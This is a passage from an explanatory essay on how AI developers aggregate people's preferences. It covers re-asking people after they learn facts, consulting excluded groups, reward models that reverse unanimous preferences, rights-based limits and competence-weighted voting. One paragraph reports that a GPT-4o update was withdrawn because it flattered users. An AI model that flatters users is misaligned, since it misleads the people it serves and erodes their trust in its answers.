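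Experiments on political opinion suggest that this assumption holds only sometimes. In 2001 Martin Gilens reported that Americans were less inclined to cut foreign aid after he told them that it took up less than 1% of their government's spending. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven experiments over 11 years in which they told Americans how many immigrants the country had. People's estimates improved, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. The exaggerated estimates may have been a result of those attitudes rather than their cause. Designers therefore can't infer what people would want if they knew the facts, and have to give them the facts and ask again.

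### Asking again after people have lived with the results

Some things people learn only from experience. In 2006, Stockholm began a trial of charges for driving into the city. About a third of residents supported the charges beforehand. A few weeks after the trial ended, a narrow majority voted to keep them, and by 2011 support had reached about 70 per cent. A developer who had treated residents' initial views as final would have dropped a policy that most of them came to support.

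In a similar case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it flattered them. Users who tested the update before its release had seemed to like it. The complaints changed the verdict, though they may not have come from the users who tested it.

This check depends on the later judgement being the better one, and a study of colostomy patients gives a reason to doubt that. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2006 that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with one considerably worse than current patients did. Both groups had the relevant experience. Current patients may have adapted in a way that makes their lives truly better, or former patients may remember the bad parts too vividly, and another survey would not show which. The check also misses anyone who left. If a chatbot drives away the users it serves worst,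 a survey a year later will not reach them.

### Consulting people who were left out

Asking the food charity's clients could overturn decisions that staff made for them in good faith. It could also raise options nobody had thought to offer, which a larger sample of the original group would be less likely to do.

The best evidence that inclusion changes decisions comes from Indian village councils. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of council leaderships for women. Because officials chose the reserved councils at random, Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo could compare villages that were otherwise alike. They reported in 2004 that councils led by women spent more on what local women had asked for. In West Bengal, these councils spent more on drinking water and roads. In Rajasthan, where women complained about water but complained about roads less than men did, they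 spent more on water and less on roads.

Those women had power, but most consultations only collect answers, so what newcomers can change depends on the aggregation rule. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, averaging gave a minority less than its proportional share, so adding people to a sample may change very little. Designers also have to decide who counts as left out, and newcomers who grew up in the same society may share the first group's mistake.

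### Options that everyone ranks lower

If everybody prefers one response to another, an aggregate ranking that reverses that preference looks plainly wrong. Every standard voting method respects unanimous preferences, a property economists call Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows how standard reward-model training can reverse unanimous preferences when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features.

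Their proof begins with three responses, whose features could be detail and warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A majority of users value detail and warmth equally, so they rank A over B over C. The other users want less detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank C over B over A. Users therefore split by the same margin on every pair, and the best fit puts B's reward halfway between A's and C's. A and B differ by one unit of detail, while B and C differ by one unit of detail and one of warmth, so the two reward gaps can be equal only if warmth has no weight.

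The example then adds a near copy of C that loses a little detail and gains slightly more warmth. The majority prefer the copy because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the others prefer it because it is less detailed. But the formula's score rises only with detail, so the copy scores below C. The full proof also adds near copies of A and B, and all the copies are so close to the originals that the fitted weights hardly change.

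A more flexible formula does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They attribute it to trade-offs between comparisons when the formula is fitted. Comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often in the data, have more influence, so the fit can override a small unanimous preference. With weighted sums, they can restore unanimity by choosing comparisons whose responses are equally far apart and that cover every direction equally. Real data are unlikely to meet these conditions, though developers could try to get closer to them.

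*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives some evidence of how often this happens. It uses rankings from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. A weighted sum fitted to 500 such groups at a time reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent of the majority ones. The paper's own method, which penalizes such reversals directly, cut these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent. The improvement is large, but it is in fidelity to the rankings, since they are the standard.

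Unanimity is also rare in large groups. Five people choosing at random between two responses will all agree one time in 16, but a million people will almost never all agree on anything controversial. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore suggest treating a few principles as the voters, so that the rule forbids a reward model from preferring a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

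Even a unanimous preference can rest on a mistake. Suppose two companies disputing £100,000 can either split it equally or go to court at a cost of £20,000 each. Each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it expects £60,000 from a trial and prefers that to a £50,000 settlement. They can't both be right, and if the true chance is 50 per cent, each can expect only £30,000 from a trial. An AI mediator that followed their unanimous preference would then leave both worse off on average. The economist Philippe Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity. They are a reason to correct factual beliefs before following a unanimous preference.

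### Setting limits from basic rights

A limit based on rights can overturn a vote, however large the majority. In 1992, 53 per cent of Colorado's voters approved a constitutional amendment that barred the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1996. Similar limits already affect AI systems, sometimes before anyone votes. For the public constitution, researchers removed hateful statements in advance, so participants could not approve them.

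Rights depend less on stakeholders' preferences because other people wrote them down, often long ago and for other purposes, so they are less likely to contain the same mistakes. They can still contain mistakes, and somebody has to interpret them. For example, a right to privacy does not settle whether a chatbot should warn a parent that a child has mentioned self-harm.

Limits can also conflict with the rule about unanimity, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man has the right to decide about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine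 reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the libertine reads it", so every outcome loses to another. A designer who wants to respect both rights and unanimity has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

### What each side has to assume

Anyone who treats an aggregate as an estimate of the truth must assume that the people whose judgments it combines are competent on the question. Ge and colleagues point out that standard reward-model training belongs to a tradition that treats people's choices as noisy estimates of one underlying truth. The assumption is less obvious in the work of Noothigattu and colleagues, who cite an earlier proposal that, where true ethical principles are unavailable, designers should use an approximation "as agreed upon by society". Society's agreement is a good approximation of those principles only if society is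 good at ethics.

The assumption also has awkward consequences for equality. If voters differ in competence and make independent errors, the most accurate rule for a choice between two equally likely answers gives each vote a weight of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

as Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982. A voter with a competence of 0.9 then has a weight of 2.20, and a voter with a competence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so one of the better voters should outvote five of the others. John Stuart Mill proposed something like this in 1861, when he argued for giving extra votes to educated people. Someone who values votes only for their accuracy can defend equal votes by assuming that competence is roughly equal, or that nobody can tell who has more of it.

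A proceduralist has to assume a criterion of fairness instead. Ge and colleagues think people can legitimately disagree about what AI systems should do, so they judge aggregation methods by axioms such as respect for unanimous and majority preferences. Not everyone will accept the majority axiom. The Borda count violates that axiom, but Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours widely acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority loves and many others dislike. Its critics object that this rewards blandness. A survey could not settle the argument, because the researchers would first need a rule for combining the answers.

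Developers cannot tell from the votes alone that the voters are incompetent. A criterion of fairness is easier to challenge, because a developer can publish it before the vote and people can object. But developers can sometimes test competence, as with drug doses, while no experiment could show that equal votes are fair.

On a question such as assisted dying, the proceduralist seems to have less to justify, because nobody can measure competence but most people accept that every adult should have an equal say. This advantage disappears when people disagree about who has a claim. Before people can vote on what a chatbot should say about eating meat, they have to decide whether animals' interests count, which is much of what they hoped the vote would settle.
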